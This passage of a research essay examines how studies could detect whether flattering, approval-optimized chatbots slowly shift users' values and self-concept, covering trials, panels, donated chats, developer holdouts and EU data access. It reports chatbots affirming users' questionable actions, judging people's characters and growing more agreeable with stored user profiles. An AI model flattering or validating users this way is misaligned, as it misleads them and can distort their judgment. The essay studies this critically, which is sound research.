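For the comparison with the average person, the standard error is about 0.054, roughly what a correlation of 0.7 would produce. So even with the baseline, the trial had slightly less than a 50% chance of finding an effect of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.17, so an effect of 0.20 is unlikely but 0.10 is quite possible.

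If the standard error for intellectual humility was similar, its confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.12. This is better evidence that little changed, though self-reported humility is hard to interpret.

A third result fits neither pattern well. Participants in the sycophantic arm rated themselves somewhat more favourably than specific people in their lives (*d* = 0.11, *p* = 0.080). The interval is about −0.01 to 0.23, so there may be no effect, or one as large as the effects on advice-seeking and social satisfaction. The score also doesn't distinguish between participants thinking more of themselves and thinking less of the other people. The second possibility is worth testing because the same participants were less satisfied with their social interactions. A new trial could test it by having participants rate themselves and the other people separately.

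Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each steering strength, but for most comparisons they pooled the two relationship-seeking versions and the two distant ones. They also adjusted their measures of psychological health for pre-trial scores. The narrow interval for emotional health implies an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.07. Their failure to find any benefit or harm from relationship-seeking is therefore more informative than the results on self-concept.

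Fang and colleagues had about 327 people for each way of talking and 109 in each of the nine groups. Without adjustment, the trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations between two ways of talking and about 0.38 between two single groups. Adjusting for earlier scores makes smaller differences detectable, but the trial could still easily have missed effects of the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

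### Why self-ratings hardly moved

The near-zero results could mean that people's views of themselves are hard to change. Participants had decades of experience of their own abilities, and a dozen conversations with a chatbot add little to that. They were evidently not ignoring the chatbot, since the conversations changed whom they wanted advice from and how satisfied they were with other people, and at the end they rated the sycophantic version as clearly more validating. If flattery easily changed how people see themselves, the trials should have found some change there too.

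Ibrahim and colleagues also found no sign that the main effects were concentrated in an obviously susceptible group. None of the primary results detectably depended on the strength of participants' social networks, how agreeable they were, or how much they had trusted AI advice beforehand. But detecting a difference in an effect between groups takes many more people than detecting the effect itself, so this check would probably have missed moderate differences.

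Alternatively, the trial may have been too weak a test of self-concept. Twelve conversations are about a fifteenth of what Nadia has between January and June. Suppose flattery raises a person's self-rating by the same small amount in every conversation, adding up to 0.20 over six months of daily use. After 12 conversations the effect would be 0.013, and detecting it would take about 89,000 people per group. If the effect levels off after a week or two, the trial should have had a reasonable chance of finding it. The null result is therefore much stronger evidence against a quick effect than against a slow one.

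The content of the flattery may matter even more than the amount. Ibrahim and colleagues defined sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, and the topics were questionable actions, such as refusing to help somebody. A chatbot that tells people they were right to refuse has not told them that they are intelligent or talented. Affirming people's views may even lower their opinion of themselves. If a participant says that she always ruins her friendships, the chatbot will agree. Participants who already think well of themselves would be told that they are right, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

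This objection is not decisive. Rathje and colleagues found that people rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence right after one conversation with a chatbot that validated their political views. If that result is correct, affirming people's opinions can affect their self-ratings, and the lack of a clear effect after three weeks needs an explanation. Perhaps the boost fades within hours, or people stop taking compliments seriously once they hear them every other day. Either would make lasting drift in self-concept less likely. Researchers could test these explanations in a trial by collecting the same self-ratings just after some conversations and just before others.

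Another possible weakness is that the chatbots in the three-week trial kept no memory between conversations, so none of them could build up a consistent picture of a participant. Nadia's chatbot, which has memory, might remind her in May that she had already shown courage in February, and connect the two occasions into a story about who she is.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving half of their participants a chatbot that received summaries of all their earlier conversations, and the other half one that received none. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, participants whose chatbot had memory gave it 84 points out of 100, and the others gave it 33. Memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their psychological health, but it made the chatbot seem more like a friend, by 3 points, and AI seem more conscious, by 5.

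This makes it less plausible that the missing memory explains everything, but it doesn't answer the question for self-concept. Kirk and colleagues did not ask people how intelligent or capable they thought they were. Their main analysis also estimates the average effect of memory across warm and cold versions, not whether memory makes flattery more effective. Testing that requires comparing the effect of flattery with memory to its effect without memory, which takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

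The reading that the trial was a weak test is the better supported of the two for slow change. The trial gives good reason to doubt that three weeks of affirmation make the average person much more conceited. It provides little evidence about the effects of six months of personal praise from a chatbot with memory, and none about values, which it didn't measure.

### After the last conversation

Only the single-session trial by Kirk and colleagues shows which effects remain after people stop using the chatbot. Its 1,506 participants had one session with one of the same five versions, then answered questions again after a month without it. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect at that point on their psychological health, whether they believed AI to be conscious, or how likely they were to seek AI companionship (1.3 points out of 100, *p* = 0.51). In the four-week trial, the effect on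 intentions to seek companionship was 5.8 points.

Kirk and colleagues infer from this contrast that it takes repeated conversations to change people's beliefs about AI in general. That may be right, but the two trials also measured those beliefs at different times. Participants in the four-week trial answered these questions in their final session, while those in the other trial answered a month after their only one. A single session might have changed beliefs just as much on the day, with the change fading over the following weeks. The effects of the four-week trial might also have faded by the end of July, but nobody asked participants then.

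In a small experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants' moral judgments still appeared shifted two weeks after a few short conversations with a persuasive chatbot, so some effects may not fade. The researchers point out that the effect of conforming to other people's opinions typically disappears within about three days, and they suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than ordinary social influence. Their experiment can't show this, because it had no human persuader. Conforming to a group is also different from hearing arguments about a case, and arguments may have a longer effect whoever makes them.

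Kirk and colleagues could have added a follow-up fairly easily. In their four-week trial, 1,820 participants reached the final session. If 86.5% of them had answered one more questionnaire a month later, as in the single-session trial, and a fifth of those had used the unsteered version, about 630 people would have remained on each side of the main comparison. With a values questionnaire before the trial and a correlation of 0.75 between the two measurements, that sample would have been large enough to detect a lasting difference of about 0.10.

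## What can a panel of ordinary users add?

The longest of those trials lasted four weeks, while many people have now used chatbots for years. A panel can follow them for as long as they keep answering surveys. Participants choose their own chatbot and talk to it about whatever they like, so researchers can study real conversations. Slow changes, such as those that follow a resignation, also have time to appear. Over several years, though, researchers have to check that people still understand the questions in the same way.

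Panels also reach people who would not join a chatbot experiment. A *probability panel* draws its members at random from the population instead of advertising for volunteers. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 members of a US probability panel about AI. According to The Next Web (2026), 10% used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, which would be about 510 and 205 people in a panel of that size.

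Volunteers can give a distorted picture of ordinary use. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) compared 800 members of a German panel who came from a random-sample survey with 1,768 who had clicked on a Facebook or Instagram advertisement. In late 2023, regular ChatGPT use was twice as common among those who had clicked on an advertisement.

### Why heavy users may change more

Random sampling makes a panel representative, but its members still choose which chatbot to use and how often. People who want validation may choose an agreeable chatbot and keep returning to it. A change in values may also come first and lead to heavier use. For example, Nadia might talk to her chatbot every day because she already cared more about independence.

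There is some evidence that people's feelings influence how much they use chatbots. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). People who felt less socially connected at one point used chatbots more for social purposes later. A single survey would show only that lonely people talk to chatbots, not which came first.

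A life event can also change both a person's values and their chatbot use. In an invented panel of 1,000 people, the chatbot has no effect on anyone's values, but 300 people go through an upheaval during the year, such as a divorce or job loss. The upheaval raises their personal-versus-social score, here called self-focus, by 0.40. It also gives them a lot to discuss, so 60% of them become heavy users, compared with 20% of everyone else.

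| | Heavy users | Change in self-focus | Light users | Change in self-focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheaval | 180 | +0.40 | 120 | +0.40 |
| No upheaval | 140 | 0 | 560 | 0 |
| Everyone | 320 | +0.23 | 680 | +0.07 |

Heavy users became more self-focused than light users by about 0.15, only because more of them had had a bad year. The difference disappears when researchers compare heavy and light users within each row, but they can do this only if they asked about upheavals. A larger panel would not make up for leaving out that question.

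### Comparing people with themselves

The simplest remedy is to compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as upbringing or a lifelong taste for praise, provided its effect on values also stays the same. The comparison doesn't help in the example above, because the upheaval happened between the two surveys.

Researchers who want to know which change came first often use a *cross-lagged panel model*. It predicts a person's self-focus at one survey from their self-focus and chatbot use at the previous survey, and predicts use in the same way. But some people may always be more self-focused and use chatbots more, and the model counts part of this stable difference as an effect. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* shows that the model's estimates can then be wrong about whether an effect exists, which direction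 is stronger, and even whether the effect is positive or negative.

The alternative proposed there, the *random-intercept cross-lagged model*, first estimates each person's usual level of self-focus and of use across all the surveys. It then analyses only departures from those levels, after removing changes that everyone shares:

self-focus now = *a* × self-focus last time + *b* × use last time + noise

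Every quantity here is a departure from the person's own usual level. The number *a* measures how much of an earlier departure carries over, and *b* shows whether unusually heavy use comes before unusually high self-focus. A second equation with the roles swapped tests for reverse causation. Suppose Nadia usually chats for 20 minutes a day, chats for 50 around one survey, and is 0.15 more self-focused than usual at the next. Cases like hers raise *b*. A colleague who always chats for an hour and is always more self-focused than Nadia does not affect *b*.

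The model needs at least three surveys, and it assumes that nothing that changes over time affects both use and values. According to *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders*, the model tends to find false effects when a slowly changing state influences both measurements. Loneliness could be such a state. In *Cross-lagged analysis of the effect of adolescent loneliness on collective responsibility*, lonelier adolescents later gave lower ratings to values concerned with collective responsibility (β = −0.19) and self-improvement (β = −0.18). That study used the older kind of model, so its estimates may be biased. But if loneliness does change values and also leads people to use chatbots more, heavy use could appear to cause a change that came from loneliness.

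The model can miss value drift caused by steady use. If someone chats for an hour a day throughout the study and becomes a little more self-focused each year as a result, the model can't connect the change to the chatbot because her use never departs from its usual level. Researchers could instead test whether the values of consistently heavy users change faster than those of light users, but that comparison brings back the differences between people that the model was meant to remove.

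Researchers still disagree about which model to use. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) argued that researchers should account for stable traits. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that adjusting for observed causes is often reasonable. That adjustment works only if researchers have observed the right causes. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* found that people who used AI more at work were lonelier, and tested whether remote work explained this. Adjusting for remote work made the link stronger, which left the explanation open. A drift study should use both approaches and ask about jobs, separations, moves and loneliness at every survey.

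### Impossible effects and earlier records

Researchers could also look for an "effect" on something that chatbots can't influence, such as whether a participant's employer closed a site that year. If heavy users report more closures than light users, the two groups had different experiences that year, which may also explain a difference in their values. This check assumes that whatever distorts the main comparison also affects the control outcome. For example, comparing site closures would reveal a difference in job losses but not one in divorces.

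Records from before people adopted chatbots offer a stronger check. Suppose the gap in self-focus between future heavy users and other people was already widening by 0.04 a year, and widens by 0.05 a year once the heavy users start using a chatbot. If the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, the chatbot accounts for at most 0.01 a year. This assumption fails when the reason for adopting a chatbot also starts the change in values. Nadia's values might be steady until the winter when she begins to doubt her job and starts talking to a chatbot about it.

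Researchers can no longer collect such records for most users. By the end of 2023, just under 48% of the people in the German comparison had tried ChatGPT. Researchers therefore need a panel that measured values before then. The GESIS Panel is a candidate, because its core questionnaire covers personality and personal values. Web-tracking records can supply the date of adoption. *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* combined surveys with the tracked browsing of 1,376 people during the first 11 months after ChatGPT's launch, so it didn't have to rely on people remembering when they started.

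Even if all these checks succeed, researchers will have estimated only the effect of using a chatbot more. To study the effect of approval optimization, they would also need to know which versions people used and how those versions behaved.

### Scoring donated chats

Surveys measure use crudely. A German question set by Wagner, Donnay and Stier (2025), in *DigiVox*, asks whether people have used ChatGPT "regularly", "occasionally" or "once or twice to try it out". Nadia would choose "regularly", and so would someone who uses it only to translate menus. Asking people how many hours they spend on it is little better. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes that such answers may reflect how users see themselves more than what they do.

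Hours of use also don't measure how much sycophancy a user encounters. Suppose Nadia reads 150 answers a month and 40% of them flatter her, while a programmer reads 600 and 5% flatter him. She reads 60 flattering answers and he reads 30, even though he uses the chatbot four times as much.

Researchers can count such answers if participants donate their chat histories. In Europe, the right of access under data protection law lets users request a copy from the developer. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers built a donation website and paid $2 for a survey, $5 for the conversations and small extra amounts for other files. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that the files include the time of each message, the model that answered and any responses the user rated. A history can therefore show when someone switched model versions and which answers they approved of.

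A single donated chat history can cover years of use. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, reaching back to each person's first use of ChatGPT. Software removed identifying details as soon as the files arrived. Researchers can use such histories to reconstruct people's past exposure but not their past values, so a donation is far more useful from someone who has been answering a values questionnaire all along.

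Many people won't donate their chat histories. In a study of regular ChatGPT users described in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and gave their history. The researchers invited those 767 to a follow-up, and 425 of them, about 15% of the original group, provided histories.

People who donate their chat logs also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) collected logs from 237 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to fictional characters and other personas. People who used chatbots more intensively or had higher well-being were less likely to donate, while long-standing users and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to. The researchers corrected for this by modeling who donates, based on characteristics like these. This kind of correction can go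 wrong if people withhold their histories for reasons the model doesn't capture, for example because they are embarrassed by how the chatbot has changed them.

Redaction creates a similar problem. The Character.AI donors could remove sensitive passages before submitting their logs. This protects them, but they may remove the passages most relevant to drift. A study could ask donors to mark where they cut text and how much, without revealing what it said.

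### Exposure that users help to create

Even a complete chat history doesn't let researchers treat a chatbot's approval as an outside influence on the user, because that approval can depend on what the user has already said. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. The researchers then compared five models' responses with and without the context of those conversations. Context made four of the five more agreeable, and the largest increase came when a model had stored a short profile of the user. Models also mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately.

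This can introduce reverse causation into the measure of exposure. Suppose Nadia comes to care more about independence after talking to a friend. She mentions it to her chatbot, which stores the fact and starts praising her independent spirit. Her flattery score then rises along with her concern for independence, even though the chatbot didn't cause the change in her values.

Researchers can separate the two sources by asking her model the same standard questions with and without her stored profile. If it flatters in 20% of its answers without the profile and 32% with it, the extra 12 points depend on information about her. The 20% depends on the product and its version, and is less open to reverse causation because she didn't influence it, although she did choose the product. But many users of one product share that figure, so comparisons have to rely on differences between products and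 on updates. Researchers can't simply discard the extra 12 points either, since a model optimized for approval may have learned to make more use of personal information.

This test requires access to the exact version Nadia used, which the developer may have withdrawn, and to the profile as it stood at the time. Asking people what their chatbot has stored about them would be a poor substitute, because many may not know. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, only 25 of 80 participants had ever asked ChatGPT to update its memory, and the chatbot could also add to it without a request.

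### What panels had found by 2026

The published panels mostly concern loneliness and well-being. None of the ones described here reports whether chatbot use predicts a later change in values.

Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes the study by Folk and Dunn, in which 979 of 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, spaced four months apart. At each survey, roughly 26–30% reported using chatbots for social purposes. Increased use predicted greater emotional isolation at the next survey, but it did not predict a decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. The different results on the two measures are a reason to doubt that chatbots had made people lonelier, and they show the risk of relying on a single question in a drift study.

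*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct link to later well-being (β = −0.03, *p* = 0.51). There was an indirect link, because people who used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavier use at that point went with lower well-being. But the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness could equally have led people to use the chatbot more. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were missing from the second survey, so the result also depends on how well the researchers corrected for dropout.

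Results from a panel can be hard to interpret. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots later had more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. But greater perceived support at the second survey also directly predicted less loneliness at the third. The study treats these findings as predictions, not causal effects.

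There is even less evidence on self-concept. In a six-country European survey covered by PsyPost, people who used social chatbots reported poorer mental well-being than non-users in every country, but their self-esteem was mostly similar and was higher only in France. With six countries tested, the French result could be chance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone attributes it to flattery.

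### A trial inside a panel

Researchers could combine the strengths of both designs by running a trial within a standing probability panel. All members would answer the same values questionnaire every year, and willing members would donate their chats. The researchers would invite a random sample of the panel to join the trial and randomly assign those who accept to the approval-trained chatbot or the comparison version. Participants would use their assigned chatbot for twelve weeks, followed by a twelve-week washout. The yearly surveys would then continue for the whole panel.

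Because the panel has already recorded the values and habits of members who decline, the researchers can see how participants differ from them and give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely accept. This can't show how people who would never join a trial would have reacted. The yearly surveys provide a long follow-up at little extra cost and can reveal changes that come about through a new job or a separation. The researchers can also compare participants with members they never invited to see whether taking part in a trial itself changes people.

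The trial can also test the panel's methods. Suppose the trial finds that twelve weeks of extra flattery raise self-focus by 0.05, while the within-person analysis gives 0.15 for similar panel members outside the trial who met about as much extra flattery over the same period. If the gap of 0.10 is too large to be chance, it suggests that the observational estimate is biased, so an estimate of 0.30 over four years by the same method would deserve little trust. Subtracting 0.10 from it would not be enough, because the bias may grow with time. If the two estimates agreed at twelve weeks, the four-year figure would be more believable, though still unproven.

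GESIS already runs a panel on digital behaviour that comes close to what such a trial would need. According to GESIS's *Collect Your Own Linked Web Tracking and Survey Data*, the panel has around 7,000 members, about half of them from probability samples, and about 700 let GESIS record their web browsing. Some members came from the older GESIS Panel, so earlier records of their values may exist. The tracking has gaps because GESIS blocks or limits recording on about 30,000 sensitive sites and stores page content for only about half of all visits.

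Outside researchers could apply to add questions free of charge in 2026, but only five minutes' worth in total, across at most two surveys. That may be too little time for even one round of the full PVQ-RR, and the random-intercept model needs three surveys. A nested trial would therefore need its own agreement and funding.

The trial would also need a large panel. If half of the 7,000 members used chatbots regularly and a third of those agreed to take part, each arm would have about 580 people. Before dropouts, and with a correlation of 0.56 between early and late scores, the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.14. Averaging several years of earlier value scores would let it detect a somewhat smaller effect. Without that averaging, the panel would have to be nearly twice as large to detect an effect of 0.10.

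## What can developers' usage data add, and who can obtain it?

A trial inside the GESIS panel would have about 580 people per arm. The developer of a popular chatbot could reach hundreds of thousands of people, and it already has *usage data*, its records of who talked to which version, when, how much and about what. Outside researchers can reconstruct only part of these records from chats that users donate.

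| Record | What a drift study could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version each user had, with dates | How sycophantic the chatbot was on each day a person used it |
| Membership of past test groups | Which differences in exposure came from random assignment |
| Full conversation histories | How much flattery each person received, and about what |
| Thumbs ratings | Which answers each person rewarded |
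| Date of last use | Who left, and which version they had at the time |

A model's name is a poor guide to what a user experienced. OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and during a test two people could have different versions on the same day. The developer can add up a user's exposure across versions. Suppose Nadia reads five answers a day, for 60 days from a version that flatters in 20% of its answers and then for 90 days from one that flatters in 30%. She will have read about 195 flattering answers.

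Researchers also need to know who stopped using the chatbot. Suppose 20% of the people on a flattering version quit, and that these people were on average 0.3 standard deviations less self-focused than their group as a whole. The remaining users would then average 0.075 standard deviations above the original group, even though nobody had changed. If hardly anyone quit the other version, a survey of current users would show a false difference almost as large as the 0.10 standard deviations that a careful trial looks for. A developer can contact the people who quit and survey them too.

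### Holdout groups

When software companies release a change, they sometimes keep a small random share of users on the old version to measure the long-term effect. To study drift, a chatbot developer would keep such a *holdout group* on a less sycophantic version for a year, with the same new features and safety fixes as everyone else. To test the effect of approval optimization and not just sycophancy, the developer would have to leave approval signals out of the holdout version's training and release decisions.

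*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* argues that a platform's users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. The same reasoning applies to experiments on their values. The developer would therefore invite randomly chosen users, obtain their consent and their answers to a values questionnaire, and only then assign them to a version of the chatbot.

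If the developer invites 200,000 people, 5% agree, and half of those answer the final questionnaire, each group will have 2,500 people. With a correlation of 0.56 between early and late scores, the study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.07. In April 2025, 200,000 people would have been one in 2,500 of ChatGPT's weekly users. For the washout, the developer could give both groups the less sycophantic version for the last twelve weeks.

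Past tests offer a cheaper alternative because users have already been randomly assigned. Suppose a developer ran ten two-week tests and gave the more flattering candidate to a random half of users in each. By chance, about 5% of users would have received it in eight or more tests, and another 5% in two or fewer. The two groups' exposure would differ by about 90 days on average, for reasons unrelated to their personalities. Researchers could invite both groups to take a values survey.

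Real tests usually include only a small share of users, so few people would have been in several. Their days of exposure would also be spread over a long period, so effects could fade in between, and the candidates would have differed in more than flattery. Users also wouldn't have answered a values questionnaire before the first test. This design might detect a large lasting effect, but finding none would be only weak evidence that there was no effect.

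### Why chats can't replace a values questionnaire

A chatbot influences what its users write, which is a problem for a developer who uses a language model to infer values from millions of conversations instead of giving users questionnaires. If the chatbot keeps asking Nadia what freedom means to her, she will write about freedom whether or not she cares about it more than before. A program that counts her references to independence would record a change in her values even if only the chatbot's questions had changed.

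Random assignment does not remove this problem, because the two chatbot versions ask users different questions. Han and colleagues' heart-trained chatbots asked fewer follow-up questions than the baseline, so their users probably had fewer occasions to explain what mattered to them. Those users' messages might have seemed shallower even if their values were the same as those of baseline users.

Researchers could analyse only the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the chatbot has replied. This reduces the chatbot's influence on the data, but earlier conversations still influence which topics people bring up and which words they use. First messages may also fail to show what people value, because people consult chatbots about their problems. Someone whose job is secure has little reason to mention security, however much she values it.

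Text could still serve as a supplementary measure if researchers checked it against questionnaires separately for each version of the chatbot. A phrase that indicates a strong concern for independence among users of one version may just be repeated from the chatbot among users of the other.

### OpenAI's study of emotional use

In their 2025 study arguing for consent, OpenAI and MIT researchers ran a four-week trial and also analysed over 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's records, without any person reading them. They used 25 automatic classifiers, each a prompt that asks a language model whether a conversation shows a particular sign of emotional involvement, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

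The study compared random users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The researchers also ran a short survey on the ChatGPT website, which 4,076 people answered, and linked the answers to internal user identifiers. This let them compare what people said with how they used the chatbot. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotional involvement in their conversations. This comparison covered only around 400 people, since it required both a survey response and conversations mostly in English.

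Among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered the typical classifier for emotional use, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. A holdout study should therefore invite a larger share of such heavy users than of other people.

The researchers also followed power users for up to three months and fitted a straight line to each person's daily rate of emotional signs. Most lines were flat or falling, and a small minority rose. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the increases. They had the exact exposure data that outside researchers lack, but they surveyed people only once and did not ask about their values.

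One of its comparisons shows how usage data can mislead. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most signs of emotional involvement appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The randomized trial, which assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice had this effect. The researchers concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. Comparing users of a flattering model with users of a plainer one is likely to mislead in a similar way, however many conversations the data include.

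### Value judgments in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, comes closer to the subject of values. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for several kinds of "disempowerment potential", from none to severe. The system grouped similar cases and summarised each group, so researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats.

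One category, "value judgment distortion potential", covers users who let the chatbot make moral judgments for them. In a moderate case, a user regularly asks whether they are a good person. In a severe case, a user says they trust only the chatbot's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Among 7,883 moderate or severe cases, the chatbot most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a user's partner toxic. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them.

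Transcripts can usually show only potential distortion, because they seldom reveal what a person's values are. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgments. They warn that distorted value judgments may still have occurred, since people may never notice them or may not come back to tell the chatbot.

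Even a perfect version of this category would not measure value drift, because it concerns judgments that don't fit the user's own values. Nadia might accept a harsh verdict on her manager one evening and return to her usual standards the next day, which would count as a distortion without any drift. If her values had changed gradually since January, her judgments in June would fit her new values and might not count as distorted. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone over time.

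Its evidence on approval is more useful. Anthropic stores rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, so the researchers could analyse over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average in all three categories (beliefs, value judgments and actions). This second sample did include conversations with signs of actual value judgment distortion, and their share of thumbs-ups was well below average. The researchers attribute this to the regret that such signs often include. Low ratings would therefore not reveal value drift in users who feel no regret.

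Training on human preferences may not increase this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit it, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Selection based on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have had a different effect.

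The ratings are also limited because they apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The potential for distortion became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but perhaps only because better models made fewer plain errors for people to complain about, which left personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The classifier was within one level of human raters in over 95% of cases, which is reassuring for broad patterns, but a one-level error could still confuse a moderate case with a severe one.

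### A legal route in the European Union

Both studies depended on the company's willingness to do them. In the European Union, researchers may soon be able to demand some of the data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the same legal category as Google and Bing, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

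Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two kinds of access under Article 40 of the law. One gives researchers a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which is of little use here because conversations are private. The other lets "vetted" researchers request internal data to study systemic risks or the company's measures against them. Under Article 40, this works as follows:

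1. The researchers show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure.
2. They explain which risk in the EU they want to study and why they need the data, and undertake to publish their results free of charge.
3. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, or to their own country's regulator, which forwards the application. For OpenAI, the deciding regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
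4. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request with a deadline.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.
6. The company gives access, for example in a secure computing environment.

Value drift is not on the Commission's list of risks, so applicants would have to connect it to one that is. Mental well-being is the most obvious choice for a study of self-concept. A study of whether people come to rank independence above security would be harder to justify.

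The route also may not cover conversations that don't involve a web search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that most such conversations may fall outside the designation. Asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, but discussing whom to vote for may not be. Nadia's conversations about her job are even further from a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

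On the other side, they argue that companies must also assess risks from "related systems", and that the chat function may qualify as one. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission's powers to investigate extend to related systems "where applicable". This argument is plausible, since a user can move between search and conversation within a single chat. But researchers can't rely on it until the Commission or a court accepts it.

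Article 40 provides only for access to data, so a vetted researcher could ask for records of an experiment that OpenAI had already run but could not make it set up a holdout group or send out a values questionnaire. Records of past experiments could still be valuable, and the Commission's 2025 rules on data access mention A/B test results among the data that researchers may request. The law also lists testing algorithms among the measures that companies can take to reduce risks, so a regulator could press OpenAI to run a trial, but this doesn't give researchers the right to require one.

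As of early October 2026, nobody could use this route for ChatGPT because the new duties did not yet apply. OpenAI said it was preparing to meet them, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*. Two days after the designation, Mast (2026) noted in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the Commission had not yet published its decision and that missing the deadline would not trigger any automatic consequence. Vetted access is already being used elsewhere. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, is using it to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

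### The precedent of the 2020 election studies

A company can also agree to an experiment, as Meta did when it worked with outside academics around the 2020 US election to test how Facebook and Instagram affect political attitudes. In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly gave some of more than 40,000 consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). After three months, people with the chronological feed had spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not detectably changed. Like this experiment, a holdout study of chatbots would need random assignment inside the real product, consent, months of exposure, and surveys linked to usage records.

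As safeguards, the academics took no money from Meta, registered their analyses in advance and had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to observe it, judged the research trustworthy in *Independence by permission* (2023) but did not consider the collaboration a model for others. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to learn what data existed. The academics could therefore miss questions worth asking, even with final control over the papers.

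*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) later challenged the experiment's comparison group. It pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency changes around the election that reduced misinformation in the usual feed, so the experiment had compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. Guess and colleagues replied that another algorithm might have produced different results, but stood by their findings for the period they had studied.

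The same could easily happen with chatbots. If a developer made its main version less flattering halfway through a trial, perhaps after bad publicity, the difference between the groups would shrink. Readers might then take a small effect as evidence that the original version was harmless. The agreement should require the company to log every change to either version, and outside researchers should measure sycophancy in both versions every week.

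### Privacy and control

Full access to conversations would expose people's illnesses, quarrels and secrets. The two company studies avoided this by using software to process the chats and pass on only labels or summaries. This protects users but makes the work harder to check. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the summaries did not always match the conversations, and an outside researcher who sees only the summaries can't find such errors.

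Participants in a holdout study could consent to closer analysis. The developer would calculate how much flattery each person received per month, while a university kept the values questionnaires. A secure system would link the two sets of records using a code for each participant, let researchers run their analyses, and release only group results. This would keep participants' answers from the developer and their chats from the university. A sample of participants could also agree to let independent raters read some of their conversations to check the developer's scores.

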